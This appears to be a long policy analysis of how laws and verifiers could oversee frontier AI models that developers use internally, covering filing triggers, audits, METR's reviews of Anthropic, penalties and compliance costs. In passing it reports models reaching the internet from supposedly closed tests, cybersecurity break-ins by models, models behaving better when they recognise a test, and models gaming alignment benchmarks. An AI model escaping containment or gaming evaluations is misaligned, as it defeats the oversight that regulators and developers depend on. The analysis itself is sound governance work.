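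With quarterly filing, a model's entire period of internal use can fall between two filing dates. If a company files every 90 days and uses each model internally for 60 days before release, in line with METR's estimate of a two-month lead, this will happen to about one model in three.

Kwon and Casper's more fundamental objection, published in January 2026, is that an internal model can change greatly without any single event that looks like a deployment. Developers release public models in distinct versions because customers build software around them and want them to stay the same. Without that pressure, engineers can retrain an internal model on the company's own code every day, give it new tools, connect it to other models, and copy it into variants that develop separately. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and modifies it daily through February. By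 March the system may have very different abilities, so a quarterly filing would describe a system that has already changed.

They therefore consider triggers based on what a system does. A duty could start when the company relies on the system for consequential work, when the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or when it runs with reduced safeguards. It could also start when the company gives the model a specified type of task, or after a pattern of worrying incidents. These triggers would apply whether the company called the system a product or an experiment, so one based on reduced safeguards would have covered OpenAI's Internal Model 1.

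Kwon and Casper present these triggers as options with drawbacks, not as a finished proposal. The main drawback is that a regulator has to rely on the developer to report what its systems do. This is less of a problem for some triggers than others. The term "relies on" is open to dispute because reliance is a matter of degree. Access to infrastructure is easier to establish because somebody has to grant it, and the company's computers normally record when that happens. A change in permissions is therefore probably the most practical of the functional triggers.

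### When small changes become material

A material-change trigger is meant to address continuous change, but most versions let the developer decide what is material. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must update the model report when a model's abilities change materially, for instance because it has new tools or more computation to run on. They must reassess the model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their earlier safety justification has been "materially undermined". On a fair reading, that standard requires comparing the current model with the one that existed when the developer wrote the justification. Kwon and Casper worry that a developer will instead judge each small change separately and find that none matters.

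Comparing each version of a model only with the one before it can miss a large total gain. Suppose that under Larkspur's framework, any gain in ability of less than 10% is immaterial, and its engineers improve Heron by 4% every week for 12 weeks. No single week's gain is material, but together they compound to 1.04^12 − 1, or about 60%. Under a cumulative rule, Larkspur would instead compare Heron with the last version it reported.

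| End of week | Gain that week | Gain since the start | Gain since the last report | Report if each change counts alone | Report under a cumulative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | No | No |
| 2 | 4% | 8.2% | 8.2% | No | No |
| 3 | 4% | 12.5% | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 4% | 26.5% | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 9 | 4% | 42.3% | 12.5% | No | Yes |
| 12 | 4% | 60.1% | 12.5% | No | Yes |

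The cumulative rule produces four reports, while Larkspur's own rule produces none. A quarterly filing due at the end of week 13 could show the full 60% gain, but that would be ten weeks after it first passed 10%.

Cumulative comparison also makes measurement easier. If Heron passes half of its test tasks, a 4% gain raises its score from 50% to 52%. Larkspur would need roughly 5,000 new tasks for each version to distinguish that gain reliably from luck. It would need about 500 for a 12.5% gain, which raises the score to just over 56%. A company that compares only one week with the next could therefore conclude in good faith that nothing is changing.

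The rule needs more detail to work. The comparison must be with the last version reported to the regulator, because otherwise Larkspur could reset the count with a private test. It should use the most capable variant, including its tools, or the company could spread its improvements across several copies. The regulator also has to choose the scale. A model that improves from 90% to 99% on a test has gained 10% by one measure, but it also fails a tenth as often, which may matter much more if the test is about breaking into computer networks.

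California already adds the compute used in later fine-tuning to a model's training total when it applies the 10^26-operation threshold, and it could treat changes in ability the same way.

The FRONTIER Act would take some of these decisions away from developers. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to set criteria for when a modification is substantial. But the criteria would have to fit the bill's definition, which leaves out retraining a model that the developer uses only in-house. SB 1047 had a better definition for this purpose. It counted any change to a model's abilities as a modification, whether the change came from more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, or combination with other software.

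For the very largest developers, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has a more promising trigger. Independent verifiers would report on each company at least every six months, and more often if they thought the risks required it. A verifier would also have seven days to send a supplementary report after determining that a new ability or a material change had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. These duties would cover internal use. The verifier, rather than the developer, would decide whether a change matters, and would judge it against the last finding, so small changes would add up. The verifier would still need to know about the changes, which depends on its access to the company's records.

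### The burden on research

Early triggers could burden ordinary research. Researchers may train many variants of a model to test an idea and discard most within days. If every variant or new tool required a filing, some researchers would avoid useful experiments, including safety experiments, and officials would receive more reports than they could read. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage legitimate research. *The California Report* similarly warns that overly broad criteria for incident reporting can hide important reports among trivial ones.

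This worry is minor for a trigger based on large training runs. The Commerce Department estimated in its Federal Register notice that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024, and that their paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year in total. A university group fine-tuning a small model would have had nothing to file. The worry is much more serious for triggers based on material changes or new permissions, because researchers at these companies routinely change models and connect them to other systems.

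Scaling each duty to what the developer can know at the time could limit the burden. For a planned run above the threshold, the developer would file only a short registration with the computation estimate and a contact. A dangerous test result, or access to sensitive systems, would require a full notice like Larkspur's. When gains added up to 10%, the developer would update only the lines that had changed, and it would confirm in its quarterly filing that it had missed nothing. A developer could still hide a test result or misstate a gain, but it would have to do so repeatedly in its written filings.

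Variants that researchers use only in a closed test environment and soon delete could be exempt, which would remove most of the filings that the objection concerns. The exemption should require live monitoring as well as isolation, because an exemption requiring only isolation would have covered some of the supposedly closed tests in which models reached the internet in 2026.

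## How claims about an unreleased model can be checked and enforced

Filings restrain a dishonest developer only if somebody can find out that they are false. Customers, researchers and competitors can notice when a released model doesn't match its description. Nobody outside the company uses an internal model, so a regulator normally hears about it only from the company.

Kwon and Casper describe the result as a circular problem. A regulator usually determines whether a law covers an activity, then demands documents, then judges whether the company has complied. To determine whether the law covers an internal model, officials need to know its training computation, abilities and uses, but they often can't demand those facts until they have established that the law covers it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a company could spend years ignoring its duty to hand over code and weights, and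 officials could not detect this unless an employee reported it or the company eventually released the model.

The problem is narrower for today's leading companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on a federal law that OpenAI has proposed, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, and officials already know who they are. But officials don't know which models each company runs in-house or what those models are allowed to do. If a newcomer avoided publicity, officials wouldn't know about the company either.

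### Registration

New York's disclosure statement, which large developers will have to renew every two years, serves as a register of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public registry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. California has no register, so its officials must work out for themselves which developers must send them a quarterly summary.

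Officials can use a register to find out whom to ask, and a company that should have registered can't later complain that nobody contacted it. But these registers list companies, not models. If Larkspur registers, officials will know its name and owners but not that Heron exists. Even if they have the power to demand Heron's test results, they might have no reason to use it.

Legislators could fix much of this with little extra work by requiring each registered developer to list every model above the threshold that its staff use for real work. A company could still omit a model. Officials could look for gaps by comparing the list with data-centre capacity and cloud companies' records, but those sources show how much computing a company does, not what it is for.

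### Audits of procedure

An auditor can check whether a developer did what it promised. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require them of every large developer. If Larkspur's framework promises a biology test before any internal use, the auditor can ask for the test's dated record and find that Heron went into use on 15 January, before the test was finished.

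The auditor in this example does not judge whether the biology test was good or whether the lab should have promised more in its framework. Khan similarly points out that under OpenAI's proposal, which would copy the state laws, the yearly audit would test whether a lab had complied with its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan recommends that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to rule on disputed redactions. A yearly audit also comes late for a model that a company uses internally for two months and then replaces.

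In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the more basic objection that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

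Cotra's objection is right about a statement such as "catastrophic risk from internal use is low", but it is weaker against most of the lines in Larkspur's notice. For example, an auditor with the logs can check whether staff reviewed 6% of Heron's code changes. This is another reason for a notice to consist mainly of countable facts, with the developer's judgement on a separate line.

### Verifiers with standing access

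The FRONTIER Act would give some outsiders much more access than an auditor gets. It would require each developer in its highest tier to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, that could see unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. The verifier could compare a filing with the underlying records, and might find a model or an incident that the filing left out. If it determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

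This is closer to how the United States supervises nuclear power. Kwon and Casper note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities and gives them real-time access to monitoring data. An AI verifier would have a harder job, since a reactor has a known design and known ways to fail.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Only the largest developers would need a verifier, so a young company with a dangerous model and few customers would face only the yearly audit. Developers would also hire their own verifiers, which gives verifiers a reason to please their clients. The bill would try to limit this conflict of interest through licensing, a ban on material misrepresentation in verifiers' reports, and a yearly study of verifiers' independence by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office.

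A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that *Politico* published in October, would also require outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, with no licence and no official standards. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects that auditors would then compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

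Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself because there are so few companies to cover, and that it might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. It would first need access to the models, up-to-date methods and people who know how to use them, and Khan thinks it currently has none of these.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, and its reviews are the best evidence of what an outsider with access can find. The reports are a good test case because they deal with Anthropic's internal use of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes notes on unreleased models, a model identified only as "Model 2", Anthropic's review before it uses a model internally, and the monitoring of that use.

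In the first review, from May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review along with an update that accounted for them. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a risk report without having the power to reject it.

The two later reviews dealt with different parts of the August report and worked under very different terms.

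| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Might Anthropic's models act against its wishes in high-stakes work? | How risky is AI that speeds up Anthropic's own research? |
| What METR could see | The internal version of the risk report, and nothing else | The private version of the report and extensive other internal data |
| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part of it | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |
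| METR's conclusion | Risk was probably low | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The October conclusion is less reassuring than it looks in the table. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report also made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

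Anthropic redacted nothing from that review and asked only for minor changes. It deserves some credit for this, since it could have stopped publication. However, METR worked from a document that Anthropic wrote, so it could criticise the argument but had little means of checking the facts.

#### A report that understated

The November work, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went further. It covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from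 figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A factor of 1.97 is just short of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is crossed when the pace of progress doubles and the doubling is plausibly due to AI. Readers of the public report would therefore have thought the company further from that threshold than its own staff did. An audit of procedure would have found nothing wrong, because Anthropic had written and published the report, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the difference.

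Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that in the first week of November Anthropic wrote in its S-1 filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in its amended filing. It is unclear whether METR's work influenced the amendment.

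This deeper access meant that the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence behind them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain how to combine it.

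By then, Anthropic had widened METR's access. On 15 October it announced that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in Japanese in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

#### Mistakes that honest companies miss

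Outside review can also make a company check its own records more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company overlooked one of the four break-ins by its models. The company used an AI agent for its first search because there were about 141,000 transcripts to cover. The agent missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing files to share with METR.

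Anthropic does not seem to have been hiding anything, since it had already published three embarrassing incidents and would have had little reason to conceal a fourth. A filing in early August would have been honest but wrong, so a ban on dishonest statements would not have helped.

METR has its role only because Anthropic invited it, and no law would stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but xAI is not on its list of past partners. The companies it works with give METR free access to their models, which it needs for its research. Depending on access is milder than depending on a fee, but it still gives a verifier a reason to avoid blunt criticism.

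### Government testing

A government can bring things to a test that no private evaluator has, such as classified intelligence and weapons expertise. In the United States, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies on developers to volunteer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, set out how it works:

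1. Federal agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models reach that level.
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more broadly.
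4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects in collaboration with the government, before any wider release.

The order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence or clearance. A company that declines faces no penalty, though Levi and colleagues expect that it might be less competitive for government contracts or a place among the trusted partners.

Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme and met the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, but gave no details of its contents. The tests and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also would not release the framework itself, which is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

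Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do badly on tests it had seen. It is harder to see why the scheme's rules should be secret. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that says it took part gave the government the full 30 days, or whether it handed over the version its own staff use with the filters off.

The main problem for unreleased models is timing. The access period comes before a broader release, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to start one. OpenAI, for example, had no planned release for Internal Model 1 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Another problem is that the framework's tests measure hacking ability but not deception or the pace of automated research.

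Even a mandatory test would have limits. OpenAI's proposal would require one before release, but Khan points out that the government evaluator could not block the model, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. The rule would therefore bind companies only to the extent that the agency had enough staff to test on time. A test also covers only the version that officials receive, and can't show how the company uses the model. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

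### Employees

An employee may know that a model exists, that it failed a test, and that the quarterly summary omitted the failure. No other source provides all three facts, which is why Kwon and Casper call whistleblower protection essential. But whistleblowing depends on an employee recognising that what they have seen matters legally and accepting the risk to their career.

SB 53 protects only employees who manage safety risks, so it may not cover an engineer who works on something else and notices that a model has too much access. If a protected employee sues and shows that their report contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. New York's law has no comparable protection.

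#### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, of a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company based the accusation on an internal investigation into how they had handled sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

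The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know. SB 53 might not help the researcher in either case, because it does not protect reports to outside evaluators. Extending it to cover reports to evaluators the company has engaged would be a small change. It would let staff correct a misleading briefing without deciding whether the matter was serious enough for the Attorney General.

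Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees have seen them happen. If those employees now say less to evaluators, METR's reviews will become less reliable in a way that readers cannot detect.

### What the law can punish

Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek a fine, and only from a large developer. The developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or failing to follow its own framework. New York will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

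Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made this complaint about Anthropic, which now has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its better-known safety policy. Calvin described the framework as weaker and said that it contains "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the document as necessary for flexibility. It is reasonable for a company to want flexibility in a fast-moving field, but if the document describes how the company handles internal use without committing it to anything, the Attorney General has nothing to enforce.

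A developer that invented a test result would violate the ban on false statements. Wording like "not yet by a factor of 2" probably would not, because it was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate and was more directly about the speed of research than about catastrophic risk. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Vague terms also cause trouble. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident" with a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of which incidents companies must report was still not settled.

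The best-known allegation under SB 53 concerns a released model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour because the company had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no fine is publicly known.

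The Midas Project compared the system card with the framework, using no inside information. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this for a model used only internally, because there would have been no system card to read.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

A company that cared only about money would compare its gain from breaking a rule with the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. If the chance is 10%, a single $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 60-day violation could cost $60 million, with an expected cost of $6 million.

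Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, or about $575 million a week, and it is probably earning more now. The table compares four maximum penalties with the April figure.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at 10% | Share of one week's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| 60 days under the FRONTIER Act | $60 million | $6 million | 1% |
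| 60 days of defying a FRONTIER Act emergency order | $600 million | $60 million | 10% |
| EU maximum, on turnover of $30 billion | $900 million | $90 million | 16% |

At that rate, the company would earn enough to cover the expected Californian fine in less than two minutes and the expected federal one in an hour and 45 minutes. The EU figure is on the high side, because the AI Act bases fines on turnover from the previous financial year, which may be far lower for a fast-growing company. The 10% is too low for the third row, since officials would be watching a company already under an order.

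Suppose a developer gains $11.5 million, or 2% of one week's revenue, by hiding a bad test result. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. A $60 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection exceeded about 19% (11.5 ÷ 60). At a 10% chance of detection, the daily fine is still too small, but a verifier with standing access might well raise that chance enough.

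The daily fine is a weaker deterrent if discovery ends the violation. If the 10% chance of discovery is spread evenly over the 60 days, a developer that gets caught is caught after about 30 days on average and owes about $30 million, so the expected cost falls to about $3 million.

Companies don't reason quite like this. Courts rarely impose the maximum penalty, so the true figures are lower. But one concealed model could involve several violations, and a proven lie about safety would bring bad publicity, shareholder lawsuits and probably resignations. For a company about to sell shares, the financial losses could easily exceed any figure in the table.

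Kwon and Casper list other sanctions that don't depend on the size of a fine. A regulator could stop a company from releasing new models until it showed that its internal use complied with the law, or the law could make executives personally liable for knowingly misrepresenting what an internal system can do. Both would probably worry a large developer more than a $1 million fine. But they point out that a regulator can't impose any penalty unless it knows that a violation has happened.

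### Orders to stop using a model

Fines punish a company only after a violation, so they are little use against a model that is about to cause a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.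 Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court before it could stop a model. It would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an outside evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

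Under the FRONTIER Act, the model could be off during a dispute, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would presumably stay on until the court ruled. If an internal model is helping to build its successor, a few weeks of litigation might be long enough to make the dispute pointless.

Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved. The government ordered its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline in June, and an official with a grudge could misuse a power to shut down a competitor's best product. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this worry by requiring every order to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The short time limits help as well. Because an AI incident can develop quickly, it seems better to let officials act first and require them to justify their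 actions within days.

Hashim is very critical of the draft overall but says it has good provisions on company security and ways of handling containment failures and automated research. Mowshowitz thinks it is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it would clearly be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision.

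Either kind of order would be hard to police for a model that was never released. When the government takes a public model offline, anybody can check by trying to use it. If the Secretary ordered Larkspur to stop using Heron, the company could rename it or keep using a copy it had retrained the week before. To find out, officials would need someone inside the company with access to the logs, or an employee willing to tell them.

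## What compliance costs in money and time

Yearly audits, quarterly filings and verifiers with standing access all cost money, and developers worry that these requirements will also delay releases. The expense is a small part of the budget for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Delays could matter much more, depending on where a duty falls in the schedule.

### Fixed and recurring costs

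A company pays some costs about once a year, however many models it builds. It pays others again with each model or version.

| Cost | Mostly fixed | Grows with each model or version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | Framework; quarterly summaries | Transparency report or model report |
| Running tests | Building the tests and secure places to run them | Running them, and repeating them after a change |
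| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Evaluators' work on each model |
| Computing power | Very little | Chips that run the tests |
| Scarce safety staff | A core team | Hours taken from other safety work |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers who know the rules | Each new statement that could turn out false |
| Delay | None | Any wait that holds up a release |

Because the laws are similar, developers can use some of the same text to comply with more than one. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single Frontier Governance Framework that covers both California's law and the EU Code of Practice. A developer that complies in California can probably reuse most of its documents in New York and Illinois. New York's requirements may grow, though. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's regulators can write further rules, while California relies on recommendations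 to the legislature to update its definitions.

Recurring costs depend heavily on what a law requires for new versions. The EU Code calls for developers to bring in outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable ones. It makes an exception for a new model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer, so a small update may cost little. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues for a rule that would be more expensive. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. They would bear that cost for every such run, even if they never released the resulting model.

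### Estimates of the paperwork

The Commerce Department estimated that its abandoned 2024 reporting rule would have taken companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. But in its Federal Register notice, the department estimated that anywhere from zero to 15 companies would report. If only five had, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

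The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) told the department that 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with quarterly filing, but offered no figure of its own. It asked for filing once or twice a year and for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) sought an independent figure by asking three chatbots to play a compliance officer. They estimated 280, 380 and 1,140 hours for the first year. This is weak evidence, because no company had ever filed under the rule and the chatbots had no records to draw on. The cost is low even at the highest estimate. At $100.61 an hour, the rate economists used for lawyers in a Californian study of privacy rules, 333 hours cost about $33,500 and 1,140 hours about $115,000.

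Rinehart also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, whose guess is much higher, at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. At the same hourly rate, that would pay for roughly three or four full-time lawyers. The guess isn't absurd, but the person who made it doesn't train frontier models.

Official estimates of the money and time paperwork requires are unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's audit office, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

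The official cost analysis of SB 53, in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), covers only the state's costs, not developers'. California's justice department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including the cost of eight staff. These figures appear to predate the amendments that sent incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, because they include money for the justice department to review those reports. The bill's sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. That is plausible for a company that already published system cards, but the sponsors did not estimate the cost.

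There seems to be no published estimate of developers' costs under New York's RAISE Act. Illinois will charge large developers a share of what its scheme costs to run. For a sense of scale, Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts about five to eight companies with full duties under the Californian law. If California passed its annual cost of $2 million on to them, each would pay $250,000 to $400,000.

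### Estimates of testing and evaluation

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The think tank priced the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation, which was the European Parliament's draft and not the Act that eventually passed. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, its figures add up to about €1.41 million:

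- **Internal tests, €644,000.** Two researchers and three operations or legal staff work for a little over five months at San Francisco salaries.
- **External evaluation, €410,000.** This price comes from talks with experts and from regulated industries, such as cars and medical devices. Academics and non-profits did most AI evaluations at the time, so there was no real market price.
- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** This part stays the same whatever the size of the model.

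The Future Society concludes that compliance would cost 0.07% of the investment in a model. The estimate makes generous assumptions about staff and salaries but leaves out testing that developers already did without a legal requirement. Tests have also become more demanding since 2023, because evaluators now have to examine agents that work for hours with many tools.

The percentage depends just as much on what counts as investment. The Future Society puts the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, which includes the purchase of all the chips, even though a company can reuse them for its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run alone. Compliance would cost 0.22% of the larger figure but between 2% and 3% of the smaller one.

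Some estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are much higher, but they are for other products. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of the total cost of an AI system. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system, such as hiring software. A fixed cost of that size might well be 17% of a small project's total. For a frontier model that cost $500 million, 17% would be $85 million, more than fifty times The Future Society's estimate. The EU Code says only that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

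There is no good public estimate of the cost of an Illinois audit, a verifier under the FRONTIER Act, or a regular notice on an unreleased model like the one Larkspur filed for Heron. The verifier would probably cost the most, since it would need skilled people inside the company all year.

### Comparison with training budgets

Frontier training programmes in 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which also cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Suppose the reports, tests and outside checks for one model cost $10 million in total, several times The Future Society's figure. That would be 2% of the cost of a $500 million programme, or 0.5% of a $2 billion one. Cost would become a serious objection only if these compliance estimates were too low by a factor of ten or more.

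Computing power adds little to the cost of compliance. Running 1,000 agents for about two months takes 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the smallest training run the American laws cover. Running a model often uses chips less efficiently than training does, but tests on that scale would probably still cost less than 1% as much as the training run.

Staff are a bigger constraint than money. The team of five in The Future Society's estimate would spend about 27 person-months on each large model, and few people can do the technical part of that work. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues more generally that money alone doesn't buy the know-how frontier labs have accumulated. If the engineer who monitors a model's test environment has to spend a month writing a report about it, the company may be less safe during that month. Nobody has measured this effect. Legislators can reduce it by asking mostly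 for facts that a company's computers already record, such as the share of code changes that staff reviewed, because a clerk or a script can report them.

The cost of legal risk is also hard to estimate. A company that complies avoids fines but still pays lawyers to check every statement, and they may advise it to publish less.

### How a review can delay a release

Delay could easily cost more than the rest of compliance. If a new model raised revenue by 2% at a company that earned $575 million a week, each week of delay would cost $11.5 million, about seven times The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs for a whole model.

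Most of the duties now in force don't require developers to delay a release. The state laws let a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release, and staff can write most of it while the tests run. Delays come from giving outsiders time to examine the model. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days (four weeks without holidays), and the voluntary US scheme allows the government up to 30 days. An earlier draft of the US order allowed up to 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

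A wait delays the release only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the earliest possible release date. Suppose Larkspur has a twelve-week plan to release another model, Egret. Its engineers need eight weeks to finish training. Other staff then need four weeks to set up servers, test the billing software and write instructions. An outside review also takes four weeks and can't start until training ends.

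If the review starts after *s* weeks, it ends after *s* + 4 weeks. The delay in weeks is *s* + 4 − 12, or zero if that number is negative.

| When the review starts | When it ends | Delay to the release |
|---|---|---|
| End of week 12, after all other work | End of week 16 | Four weeks |
| End of week 9, mostly alongside launch work | End of week 13 | One week |
| End of week 8, fully alongside launch work | End of week 12 | None |

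The same four-week review can therefore delay release by anywhere from zero to four weeks. Larkspur controls much of the delay, because it can agree contracts and set up secure accounts for the reviewers before training ends.

A 30-day review starting at the end of week 8 would delay Egret by two days, and a 90-day review would delay it by almost nine weeks. Evaluators under the EU Code and officials under the US order could work at the same time on the same version. If they worked one after the other, for 28 days and then 30, Egret would come out 30 days late.

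A review that causes no delay today may cause one later. If Larkspur cut its launch work to three weeks, Egret could be ready for release after 11 weeks, but the review would still end in week 12. As AI speeds up the rest of a company's work, a fixed waiting period is more likely to become the longest step.

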